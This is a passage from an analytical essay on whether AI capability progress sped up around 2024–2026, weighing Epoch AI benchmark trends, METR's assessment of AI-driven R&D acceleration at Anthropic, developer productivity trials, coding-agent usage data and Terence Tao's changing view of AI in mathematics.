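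They then fitted eight curves to each measure. Three were built from straight lines: a single line, a line that could bend once, and separate lines for reasoning models and for all others. The other five steepen at different speeds, and the fastest reaches infinity at a finite date.

A flexible curve nearly always fits past scores better than a straight line, even if its bends don't reflect any real pattern. The researchers therefore fitted each curve only to the models released up to a cutoff date and used it to predict the scores of later ones. Then they moved the cutoff forward by one model and repeated the test. They had decided in advance to judge the curves mainly by their prediction errors over the six months after each cutoff.

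Epoch found that three of the four measures rose faster than a single trend line from 2023 onward would predict. Across those three, separate trend lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models began with a one-off gain and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. The result held under four ways of choosing the data, including one that kept only record-setting models and one that corrected for companies releasing models more often.

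On any one measure, though, several of the steepening curves, which have no break, also did well. The analysis is therefore better evidence that progress sped up than that it did so at a particular moment. The researchers also knew about reasoning models when they chose the eight curves, and testing on later data can't fully correct for picking a dividing line in hindsight.

WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its scores best. Epoch suggests that developers may not have focused their training on such constrained conditions. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, so its test could easily have missed a real change.

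Epoch also warns that the three measures that sped up rely heavily on mathematics and programming. Answers in these fields can be checked automatically, which makes the fields well suited to reinforcement learning, and AI companies have deliberately worked on them. The measures also overlap, since the ECI includes some of the same tests as the mathematics index, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three separate findings would be. None of them tests whether an assistant notices that the analyst has asked for the wrong table, and that ability may have kept improving at the old pace.

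### Two ways to split the record

Epoch AI has published two pairs of growth rates for the ECI that look inconsistent at first because they split the record differently. An analysis with data up to December 2025 split it by date, and an update with data from September 2026 split it by type of model.

| | Split by date | Split by model type |
|---|---|---|
| Period covered | December 2021 to December 2025 | March 2023 to June 2026 |
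| Slower pace | About 8 points a year, before April 2024 | About 6 points a year, for non-reasoning models |
| Faster pace | About 15 points a year, after April 2024 | About 14 points a year, for reasoning models |
| Can the two lines have a gap between them? | No | Yes |

The two faster rates agree within their uncertainty, which for the date split runs from 13 to 18 points a year. The slower rates differ partly because they cover different years. The date split includes the rise from the models of late 2021 to GPT-4, while the type split begins with GPT-4 in March 2023. The best score then barely rose for a year, from 126.2 to 126.5 by the end of February 2024.

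GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out after April 2024 but weren't reasoning models, so they count towards the faster pace when models are split by release date, but towards the slower pace when reasoning models are separated from the rest.

The last row of the table matters most. In the type split, the reasoning line starts at 137.3 on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, while the other line is at about 132.6. That gap of nearly five points equals about nine months of progress at the older pace. In the date split, Epoch required the two lines to meet, so the same gap must appear as a steeper slope or an earlier bend.

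### What caused the break

The date of the break seems to rule out reasoning models as the cause. Epoch AI's best estimate is 8 April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model. The 90% interval ends on 19 August, still more than three weeks before that model.

The evidence from METR's time horizons is less settled. Epoch found that their growth sped up by 40% in October 2024, just after the first reasoning models appeared. But another analysis refitted the trend thousands of times, leaving out a random fifth of the leading models each time, and found a median date of about April 2024 for the change.

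These early dates may be a side effect of the method. Suppose Epoch's two trend lines, one for each model type, are exactly right, and nothing changed until September 2024, when scores jumped by nearly five points and began to climb at 14 points a year instead of 6. Extended backwards, the steeper line meets the older one in early February 2024. A fit that allows a change in slope but not a jump will therefore tend to put the change between February and September. Since April falls within that range, an estimated break then is weak evidence against reasoning models as the cause.

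Non-reasoning models' scores are better evidence for an earlier change. In Epoch AI's table, their best score barely moved in the year up to Claude 3 Opus, in February 2024, then rose by 11 points over the next year, up to GPT-4.5. METR's time horizons follow a similar pattern. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a non-reasoning model from June 2024, reached about 19 minutes, more than double the previous best of under 9. OpenAI's o1-preview, one of the first two reasoning models, reached 22 minutes that September, and an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 30 in October.

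These figures are uncertain. GPT-4's ECI could be four or five points off in either direction, so the apparent lack of progress over the next year may be partly measurement error. The uncertainty ranges for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview on METR's tasks also overlap almost completely. Even so, it would be odd for non-reasoning models to improve so much in 2024 if writing out long reasoning were the whole explanation.

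Several things changed at about the same time. Epoch mentions more computing power while a model answers, heavier use of reinforcement learning, and models writing out their reasoning, and it warns that its two categories don't separate these cleanly. Reinforcement learning could have improved ordinary models first and then produced reasoning models, which would explain why the change seems to begin before them, but the published scores don't show whether that happened.

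The cause of the faster pace affects how long it will last. If the faster pace came from moving more of the training budget into reinforcement learning, it should eventually fade. For example, if a developer's total computing power triples every year while the share for reinforcement learning goes from 1% to 10% to 50%, computing power for reinforcement learning grows thirtyfold in the first year and fifteenfold in the second. Once the share stops rising, it grows only threefold a year, the same rate as total computing power. Epoch's data show no such fade up to June 2026.

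A new training method that brings both a jump and faster progress is roughly what defenders of a real threshold predict. But the ability they say AI needs to become a partner is different from solving problems with checkable answers. Reasoning models can improve quickly at mathematics and still forget every correction when a session ends.

### A second break

Epoch's public data show no further break in the trend up to the summer of 2026. Claude Fable 5, the leading model in June, scored 162.5, compared with 162.0 on the trend line. The leading models since October 2025 all scored within about two points of the line, although Epoch fitted the line to these same models, which makes the match look closer. But if the pace had doubled in October 2025, the leading model in June should have scored about nine points above the old trend. No model in Epoch's data from the next two months scored higher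 than Claude Fable 5.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November after an 11-week investigation, reported a different finding from inside Anthropic. METR's staff held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

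They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't surprise them. The main published measurement, which Mowshowitz quotes, uses Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

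That interval doesn't include uncertainty about how to do the analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that other analysis choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR says the lower figure may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

Epoch's table suggests that catching up also played a part. In September 2025, Anthropic's best public model scored 146.9, about three points behind GPT-5, but by June 2026 Anthropic led. Its best public score rose by about 13 points a year from February 2024 to September 2025 and about 22 a year from then until June 2026, a speed-up of 1.7 times. The best score from any company rose by only about 15 points a year between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5. One company can therefore speed up sharply without the best available assistant improving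 any faster. If the comparison runs to mid-August, when Anthropic had still not beaten its June score, the speed-up drops to 1.4 times.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that Anthropic reported a speed-up of 1.7 times alongside its Haiku 5.5 model, and that METR's estimate is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. Three of these finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* If they are as good as METR's figures imply, public scores should rise above Epoch's line once Anthropic releases them or their successors.

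METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. On the simplest reading, Anthropic is moving twice as fast as before with AI's help and would be moving about 1.2 times as fast without it. Staff told METR that AI mostly assists researchers and doesn't yet do much research alone. This suggests that most of the gain comes from people and AI working together, but METR's estimate doesn't show how much comes from using AI as a tool and how much from working with it as a partner.

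Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers go faster. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the company was also preparing to sell shares to the public. Evidence of rapid progress might appeal to investors. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, which makes its judgement more credible, but readers still have to take much of it on trust.

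Even if every score is right, 1.9 could still be too high. Infobae reports METR's concern that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make ordinary progress afterwards look fast. The index also favours tasks that are easy to check. Chan and Huamani add that the acceleration might not extend to "messy" tasks that are harder to define, which include much of what a thinking partner does. A second change of pace therefore seems likely inside Anthropic, at least on well-specified work, but it is unproven for the assistants that most people use.

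### How long a change can stay hidden

Suppose the pace rises to *k* times its old rate of *r* points a year. The time it takes for the extra gain to exceed a margin of error *m* is

$$t=\frac{m}{r\,(k-1)}$$

If the pace doubled from 14 points a year, the extra gain would be hard to detect until it exceeded the margin of error in a model's score. Epoch AI's earlier table gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154.0, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. The extra gain would take 4.4/14 of a year, or nearly four months, to exceed the 4.4 points between the score and the top of that interval. The later table gives the same model 153.1, with an upper limit of 155.1, which shortens the wait to under two months. The newest scores tend to be less certain. With Claude Fable 5's margin of 3.3 points, the wait would be nearly three months.

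This calculation is too optimistic, because it treats the trend as exact and assumes that every new model lands on it. Epoch also publishes a band that allows for both problems and should contain the next leading model 90% of the time. If the pace had doubled on 9 June 2026, a typical leading model wouldn't have risen above the band until about 12 November, five months later. New leading models had been arriving every seven or eight weeks on average, so the first clear signal could take almost two months longer. At 1.4 times the old pace, a typical leading model would still be inside the band on 1 January 2027, when Epoch's projection ends.

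Raising the alarm sooner means more false alarms. Even if nothing has changed, each new leader has about a 5% chance of landing above the band. With seven new leaders a year, there is a 30% chance that at least one will. Requiring two in a row would cut that to under 2% if their errors are independent, but would add seven or eight weeks to the wait. Researchers can test any such rule by adding an acceleration of known size to simulated scores and counting the months until the rule detects it. They also need to run the rule on simulated scores with no acceleration to measure how often it gives a false alarm.

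The speed-up of 2024 took longer than this to establish. METR's first paper on time horizons, in March 2025, raised the possibility but had data on few recent models. Epoch's split by date used scores up to December 2025, 20 months after its estimated break. The delay was partly because nobody knew in advance which measure to watch or what sort of change to look for.

Access to a company's internal data avoids the wait for public releases, but it doesn't remove all delay. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judges it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR published that judgement on 5 November, 16 weeks later.

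Some of the delay came from how Anthropic described its results. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public report in August described the speed-up from AI as "not yet" a factor of two. In the private version, the company's central estimate was just below two, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR also said that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration (KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). A reader of the public report could reasonably have concluded that the threshold was still some way off.

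### Signs that could come first

General scores may also not reflect a change in how people work with AI. Some narrower signs could appear earlier, but each can be misleading.

One sign is that an assistant's success rate on long jobs approaches break-even, the point at which handing a job over saves time. A record set at a lower success rate can be a false alarm. In late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 set a record with a 50% horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes. But its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as for older models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The analyst would have gained little from that record, because she needs an assistant to be right 83% of the time before she hands over her hour-long investigation. Newer models have since exceeded both figures.

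A single high score can also be noise. According to Understanding AI, Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon contributed a lot to the impression that progress was accelerating, because it was double that of the previous leader, released only two months earlier. A similar result from another company's model would be much better evidence than the record itself, since estimates of such long horizons are so uncertain.

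Another sign is a rise in the share of an assistant's work that people accept without changes. This is a better measure than a test score because people can reject work for faults that a test doesn't check for. In March 2026, METR reported that software maintainers would reject about half of the code changes that had passed an automated benchmark's tests. If the pass rate rises from 40% to 60% and maintainers still reject half, the share of usable work rises only from 20% to 30%. However, reviewers who are tired or have come to trust the assistant may accept more work even if it hasn't improved.

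A growing gap between what models can do and what people let them do could precede a sudden change, because one new product or permission might close it. At the end of 2025, Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* relayed a report that OpenAI was finding better models made little difference to the average ChatGPT user, whose questions existing models already answered well enough. But such a gap may never close, since someone who wants a film recommendation has no use for more ability, and a hospital may have good reasons for keeping a doctor in charge. The gap is a more convincing sign of a coming sudden change if some people already delegate much more than others with the same job and model, and get good results.

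The share of work that people delegate completely is a more direct measure of the change. In an August 2025 survey, 132 Anthropic engineers said they could fully delegate up to 20% of their tasks, mostly tedious ones. Shibu (2025), in *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI*, also reports that they often took questions to Claude instead of to colleagues. A sharp rise from that 20% would show that working relations were changing, but it could simply mean that people were delegating more tedious work. The assistant would then be a more useful tool, but people would still do as much of the thinking as before. A researcher would therefore need to record which tasks people delegated as well as how many.

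People's own estimates of how much faster they work are quick to collect but hard to trust. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic's staff, in informal polls, estimated an average speed-up of about 12 times from the best internal model, double what they had reported for a previous model a few months earlier. METR called these polls very weak evidence. In an earlier review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had criticised a staff survey for its sample size and framing, and noted that it is hard to get accurate answers to such questions.

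Even if the answers are accurate, that wouldn't mean the company moves 12 times as fast. Suppose AI makes 55% of the work 12 times faster and leaves the rest unchanged. The whole job then takes 45% of the old time plus about 5%, so it gets done about twice as fast. Waiting for experiments or for other people's decisions could easily take up the unchanged 45%.

AI that matched top researchers could itself change the pace of progress. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot survey of eight experts and ten "superforecasters" (people with a strong record of prediction). They estimated how likely the pace of progress was to more than triple if AI matched top researchers on various research tasks by 2027. However, AI might match people on the tasks that are easiest to test while something else, such as choosing which experiments to run, still limits the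 pace.

Revenue shows what people value enough to pay for, but total AI revenue can grow at an increasing rate even when no company's growth rate rises. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was growing at a rate of 8 times a year in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing 3 to 4 times a year and Anthropic's about 10 times. As the faster-growing company becomes a larger share of the total, the total grows faster even if both companies keep their old rates. For example, if two companies start with revenues of 100 and 10 and grow 3.5 and 10 times a year respectively, their combined revenue grows 4.1 times in the first year and 4.9 times in the second.

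A useful sign of partnership would be how often an assistant's objections change what the person does. The analyst could count how many times a month she abandoned or rewrote a request because the assistant had noticed a problem with it. A rising count might only mean that the assistant had become more persuasive, or that she had stopped arguing, so she would have to check weeks later whether some of the objections had been right.

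## Programming: what changed in the winter of 2025–26

Programmers give the clearest accounts of a threshold. Many say coding agents became far more useful within a few weeks at the end of 2025, and some name the month. Companies and researchers were collecting data on programmers' use of AI at the time, so we can compare these accounts with the data.

### What programmers reported

Andrej Karpathy, a former AI researcher at OpenAI and Tesla, makes the strongest claim. In a February 2026 post that Willison (2026) quotes, he writes that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". He says the change was not gradual and credits models that produce better work, stay coherent for longer and keep going on large tasks. The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work* (2026) gives his example of a video analysis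 dashboard, which an agent built in 30 minutes from a description in plain English. He says it would have taken a weekend three months earlier.

On 4 January, the programmer Simon Willison wrote that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 felt like one of those moments when models get "incrementally better in a way that tips across an invisible capability line". He said that much harder coding problems then suddenly come within reach.

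Karpathy's wording implies a jump in capability, because he describes agents going from not working to working. If he is right, the winter's models should have scored far above those of early autumn. Willison describes a usefulness threshold, which models could have crossed without a large rise in scores.

Karpathy's figures fit Willison's claim fairly well. According to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* (2026), he did about 80% of his coding by hand in November and left 20% to agents, then reversed those proportions in December. Agents that did a fifth of his coding in November already worked to some extent, and he says that his claim comes with "asterisks". A modest improvement could have caused the switch if it made agents reliable enough to be worth using on many of his jobs at once.

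Willison has collected similar accounts under the tag "november-2025-inflection". The writer and programmer Paul Ford says that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, suddenly got much better in November, and that he has since finished side projects he had put off for a decade or longer. Max Woolf, previously a sceptic, says Opus 4.5 and its successors are an order of magnitude better than models from only months before. But a collection with that tag probably includes few people who noticed no change.

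Some programmers remember the period differently. *An AI Odyssey, Part 4*, a post on John D. Cook's blog, describes two big improvements, one in the summer of 2025 and another in December and January. The writer estimates that AI helped with 20% of his coding effort in August and about 60% after the second improvement. In *November Inflection*, Fowler (2026) quotes Adam Tornhill, who wrote his last lines of code by hand sometime in late 2025, after almost four decades of programming, without realizing they were his last.

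### Five models in a month

*November Inflection*, an entry on the software author Martin Fowler's website, and Willison's January post both date the releases of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to November 2025. Opus 4.5 came out on 24 November, but OpenAI announced GPT-5.2 on 11 December, in *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025). Willison's tag page instead names GPT-5.1, which OpenAI announced on 12 November. Google's Gemini 3 Pro followed on 18 November, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model for coding agents, on 19 November.

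That makes five notable releases in 30 days. If Ford is right that Claude Code improved in November, GPT-5.2 can't be the reason. Karpathy's December date fits GPT-5.2, but he may also have needed a few weeks to discover what Opus 4.5 could do. We can't tell from the dates alone which model mattered most.

Opus 4.5's scores at release suggest a modest improvement. *Anthropic Rolls Out Claude Opus 4.5* (Kanchwala, 2025) gives Anthropic's figures for SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix real software problems. Opus 4.5 solved 80.9%, compared with 77.9% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and 77.2% for Anthropic's own Sonnet 4.5, released eight weeks earlier. It failed on about a sixth fewer problems than Sonnet 4.5. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5* gives it 152 points on the general index, one behind Gemini 3 Pro and four ahead of Sonnet 4.5. It did set a record on METR's time horizon at 50% success,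 but not at 80%.

This fits Willison's claim better than Karpathy's. The scores may still not reflect part of what Karpathy noticed, since fixing one well-described bug doesn't require much persistence. Willison didn't write about an inflection point until nearly six weeks after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. His post from release day, *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult* (2025), has a much more cautious title.

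### How long people let an agent work

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracks how long turns in Claude Code lasted over the same months. A *turn* starts when Claude begins to work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn stayed around 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes around the start of October 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

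Turn lengths rose smoothly across model releases. Anthropic argues that they should have jumped with each new model if people's willingness to let Claude work depended only on its ability. The longest turns had also been getting longer for about eight weeks before Opus 4.5 came out. This counts against the idea that agents suddenly started working in December, though not decisively. Anthropic plots a seven-day average, and users don't all try a new model on its first day, so a sudden improvement could look like a gradual rise over several weeks. Better models may also finish the same job sooner, which shortens turns.

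After mid-January, the longest turns became somewhat shorter. Anthropic suggests people had gone back from hobby projects to narrower tasks at work. The number of users also doubled between January and mid-February, which could have lowered the 99.9th percentile of turn length even if existing users kept the same habits. Suppose 1,000 out of a million turns last longer than 45 minutes. If cautious beginners added another million turns, all of them short, only one turn in 2,000 would last that long, and the 99.9th percentile would fall below 45 minutes.

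People also supervised Claude differently as they gained experience. Claude Code asks for permission before each action by default, but users can switch to full auto-approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions, and those who had reached 750 did it in over 40%. The more experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking every step to watching for trouble.

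Growing trust could plausibly explain the change, but the two groups probably differed from the start. Anthropic included only people who had signed up after 19 September 2025, and it published its results on 18 February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that much may already have been more willing to trust it in their first week.

Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. Part of its evidence is that, among its own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

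Anthropic was measuring its own product, and it benefits if customers believe they can safely delegate more. The turn lengths are fairly reliable because they come from usage logs, but the success rates are weaker evidence because Anthropic used Claude itself to determine which tasks were hard and which had succeeded.

### Two trials and a survey

A randomized trial can test what usage data can't, which is whether people get their work done faster with AI than without it. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran one for METR between February and June 2025. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks from software projects they had worked on for five years on average. The researchers randomly chose the tasks on which each developer could use AI. They defined the effect as

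$$S=\frac{\text{average time with AI allowed}}{\text{average time without AI}}-1$$

The work took 19% longer with AI. Before starting, the developers had expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had done so by 20%.

Becker and colleagues don't claim that AI slows everyone down. These developers knew their projects unusually well, and the projects had high standards for new code. Fewer than half of the developers had previously used Cursor, the trial's main AI tool. But the trial shows that experienced people can be wrong even about whether AI saves them time. That is a reason for caution about the reports from the winter, though it applies less to Karpathy, who says AI mainly lets him do more rather than work faster.

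METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, and published the results early the next year (METR, 2026).

| | First trial | Follow-up, returning developers | Follow-up, new developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of developers | 16 | 10 | 47 |
| Change in time with AI | 19% more | 18% less | 4% less |
| Confidence interval | 2% to 39% more | 38% less to 9% more | 15% less to 9% more |
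| Time for a task that takes an hour without AI | 71 minutes | 49 minutes | 58 minutes |

METR describes the result for returning developers as a "speedup of -18%". The minus sign refers to the time taken, so the developers finished sooner with AI, not later. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, warns against citing the follow-up as proof of an 18% boost to productivity. Both of the follow-up's confidence intervals include no effect, and METR calls the data unreliable.

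The main problem is that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take him 20 by hand. Another completed none of the tasks he was assigned to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made working by hand even less attractive. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

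A trial can miss most of AI's benefit if developers hold back the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour by hand. AI saves 4% of the time on seven of them and half the time on the other three, or about 18% overall. If she leaves those three out of the trial, the measured saving is only 4%.

METR therefore thinks the true gain was probably larger than its estimates. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and found a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. So the developers had some idea where AI would help, which makes it more likely that the tasks they held back would have raised the average. But even on the promising tasks they submitted, the gain was far smaller than Karpathy's example suggests.

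The trials also can't show when anything changed. METR gives results by group of developers but not by month, and the follow-up began about three months before the first of the winter's models came out. The shift from 19% more time to 18% less for the returning developers is weaker evidence of a reversal than it seems, because the first figure includes six people who didn't return and the two confidence intervals overlap.

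METR (2026) then surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and founders, between February and April 2026. It asked about the value of their work as well as their speed, because people may use AI to do low-value work quickly. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. On one of the questions about value, the median answer was that AI made their work worth 1.3 times as much in March 2025 and twice as much in March 2026, and would make it worth 2.5 times as much by March 2027.

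There are good reasons to doubt these multiples. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could check the public work of two of them, and it is confident that both were exaggerating. Even if the multiples are accurate, a rise from 1.3 to 2 over a year could have been either a steady climb or a sudden jump in December.

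### Output after the winter

If programmers started handing over much more work to AI, there should be more code. GitHub, where many programmers store and share their code, saw a sharp increase. GitHub (2026) reported in April that the use of coding agents had "accelerated sharply" since the second half of December. It had begun working to increase its capacity tenfold in October 2025, but by February it had decided it needed to plan for a thirtyfold increase.

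GitHub was explaining a series of outages, so it had a reason to emphasize the surge. Its charts also had no numbers on the vertical axis. Gergely Orosz, who writes a newsletter for software engineers, obtained the missing figures and reported in *The Pulse* that the load on GitHub's systems had grown about 3.5 times over two years, with a good part of the growth in recent months. That is a large increase, but much less dramatic than it looked on the charts.

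Growth continued after the winter. According to GitHub's *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* (2026), programmers and their agents made 2.9 billion commits (saved sets of code changes) a month by August, up from 1.4 billion in April. That is growth of about 20% a month, which suggests that more people kept adopting agents, or that existing users kept giving them more to do. If a large group of programmers had only changed their habits in December, output should have risen once and then levelled off.

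The number of commits probably exaggerates the increase in useful work, though. Commits more than doubled, but merged pull requests, which are sets of changes accepted into a project, grew by 44% over the same period, from about 90 million a month to 130 million. An agent may save its work more often than a person does, or produce changes that nobody accepts. Becker and colleagues had already warned against using such counts to measure productivity, because AI can lead people to write longer code or split the same work into smaller pieces.

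### Why it felt sudden

Better models are the most obvious explanation. In LeadDev's *Why GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 are a leap forward for coding* (2026), Willison credits reinforcement learning on code. He was especially impressed that models could now use other tools for hours without getting worse. In the same article, the programmer Peter Steinberger calls the step from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 "massive". He also says that in about May he was amazed when a prompt produced code that worked first time, and that he now expects it. His expectations could have changed this way if first-time success had gone steadily from occasional to usual.

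The software around the models was improving too. In his entry, Fowler attributes part of Opus 4.5's impact to Claude Code. When Anthropic released the model, it also added Claude Code to its desktop app, let users run several sessions at once and improved Claude Code's planning mode, according to TestingCatalog. In the improved mode, Claude asks clarifying questions before it starts work.

The effects of the model and the software can't always be separated. OpenAI trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to work with *compaction*, in which the agent condenses the history of a long session when it is about to run out of context, then continues. An agent that used to stop halfway through a large job might now finish it, even if it was no better at any single step. Claude Code already had a version of this, so compaction alone can't explain the reports about Claude.

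Price may have mattered as well. Opus 4.5 cost $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, a third of what Anthropic had charged for Opus 4 in May, as The Decoder reported. A programmer who had used Anthropic's most capable model sparingly because of its price could now afford to use it all day, and AI would have seemed more capable to her as a result.

Fowler's entry and Willison both point out that many people spent the Christmas break trying the new models. This explains why so many noticed a change at the same time, and why the longest turns in Claude Code peaked in early January, but not why people kept using agents after they went back to work. GitHub's figures didn't fall back in the new year, as they would have if people had used agents only over the holidays.

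The change was probably spread out over time because people came to trust agents gradually. Auto-approval in Claude Code rose over hundreds of sessions, which is too slow to explain Karpathy's switch within a few weeks. But this gradual rise could explain why output kept growing into the summer, as people who had first tried agents in December gave them more freedom.

On this evidence, Willison's explanation is more convincing than Karpathy's. Several moderately better models came out within a month, one of them much cheaper than its predecessors, and a holiday gave many programmers time to try them. For some programmers, a modest improvement was enough to make delegation worthwhile. Without the holiday, these programmers might have changed their habits at different times over the spring, and fewer people would remember a turning point.

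A direct test would be to give one group of developers the autumn models in January's software, and another group the January models in the autumn software. If the second group delegated much more than the first, the models would explain most of the change. The test would work best with developers new to both the models and the software, since people who already trust an agent may keep delegating whichever model it runs.

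### What programmers handed over

Programmers mostly handed over writing code to AI but kept most of the decisions about what to write. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. It separated planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counts as finished, from execution decisions, such as which files to change. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the execution decisions.

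Over the seven months, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the combined share for writing and data analysis rose from about 10% to 20%. Anthropic also estimated what each session's work would cost on a freelance marketplace, and the average rose by 27%. Some of this may reflect a change in who was using Claude Code, since managers, salespeople and lawyers were among its fastest-growing groups of users. As in Anthropic's earlier study, a model classified the sessions, and the company couldn't see whether anyone used the results.

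A person's own knowledge of the subject still made a difference. Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if the person achieved what she wanted and there was hard evidence of it, such as passing tests. People who seemed new to the subject of their task managed this 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for those with at least intermediate knowledge. Each instruction from an expert also led Claude to take about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice. Knowing how to program mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs had a verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%.

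Agents had taken over most of Karpathy's coding by January, but in his post that month he complained that they don't ask for clarification, present trade-offs or push back when they should. A thinking partner needs to do all three. Anthropic's autonomy study, however, found that Claude Code did some of this. When it stopped on its own, the most common reason was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Another 13% of stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. It also asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

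Both accounts can be right, because an agent can offer three ways to build a feature without mentioning that the feature is a bad idea. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments, and that features such as planning mode may prompt some of the questions. Anthropic's list of common reasons Claude stops doesn't include disagreeing with the user's goal.

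The 70% figure for planning is an average over all seven months, so it doesn't show whether people were leaving more of the planning to Claude by April than in October. If people's share of the planning fell from month to month while success rates didn't fall, that would be better evidence of a move towards partnership than commit counts. Even then, someone would have to check whether Claude's plans were improving or people had just stopped questioning them.

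## Mathematics: from unreliable assistant to co-author

Mathematicians have usually had to read a proof to judge it, whereas programmers can run an agent's code to see whether it works. An assistant that wrote plausible nonsense could therefore waste more of a mathematician's time than it saved. That changed during 2026. Terence Tao, a Fields Medallist at the University of California, Los Angeles, predicted in 2023 that AI would be a trustworthy co-author by about 2026, and he has kept reporting on its progress since.

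### Tao's changing verdict

In *Embracing change and resetting expectations*, Tao (2023) reported that GPT-4, given the first few pages of a recent paper, produced half a dozen intelligent questions that an expert might ask at a talk. It could also suggest promising leads. But its mathematics often turned out to be nonsense, and he had to read it line by line because the stylistic signs by which he normally spotted a hopeless argument were little help.

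He nevertheless expected "2026-level AI, when used properly" to be "a trustworthy co-author in mathematical research, and in many other fields as well", if it was combined with programs that verify formal proofs, internet search and software for symbolic mathematics.

In September 2024, after trying an OpenAI model on difficult problems, Tao said it was like advising "a mediocre, but not completely incompetent, graduate student". OpenAI's *Terence Tao* (2026) repeats this remark and describes his move from cautious experiments to regular use, including images and code for a paper on prime factors. Early in 2026, he said that events had moved slightly faster than he expected. Nicholson (2026) reports in *Terence Tao* that, at a conference that March, Tao called current models "ready for primetime" in mathematics and theoretical physics. By June he was reporting *formalisation* tasks (translating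 mathematics into code that a computer can check) finished within hours.

OpenAI published both accounts of Tao's change of mind and has an obvious reason to choose flattering remarks. Making images and code is also the work of a tool. In a February interview with The Atlantic, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Overconfident AI* (2026), Tao complained that AI usually gives no good indication of how confident it is in an answer. That same spring, Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, still introduced AI as a term for a broad range of computer tools.

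### From finding papers to proving theorems

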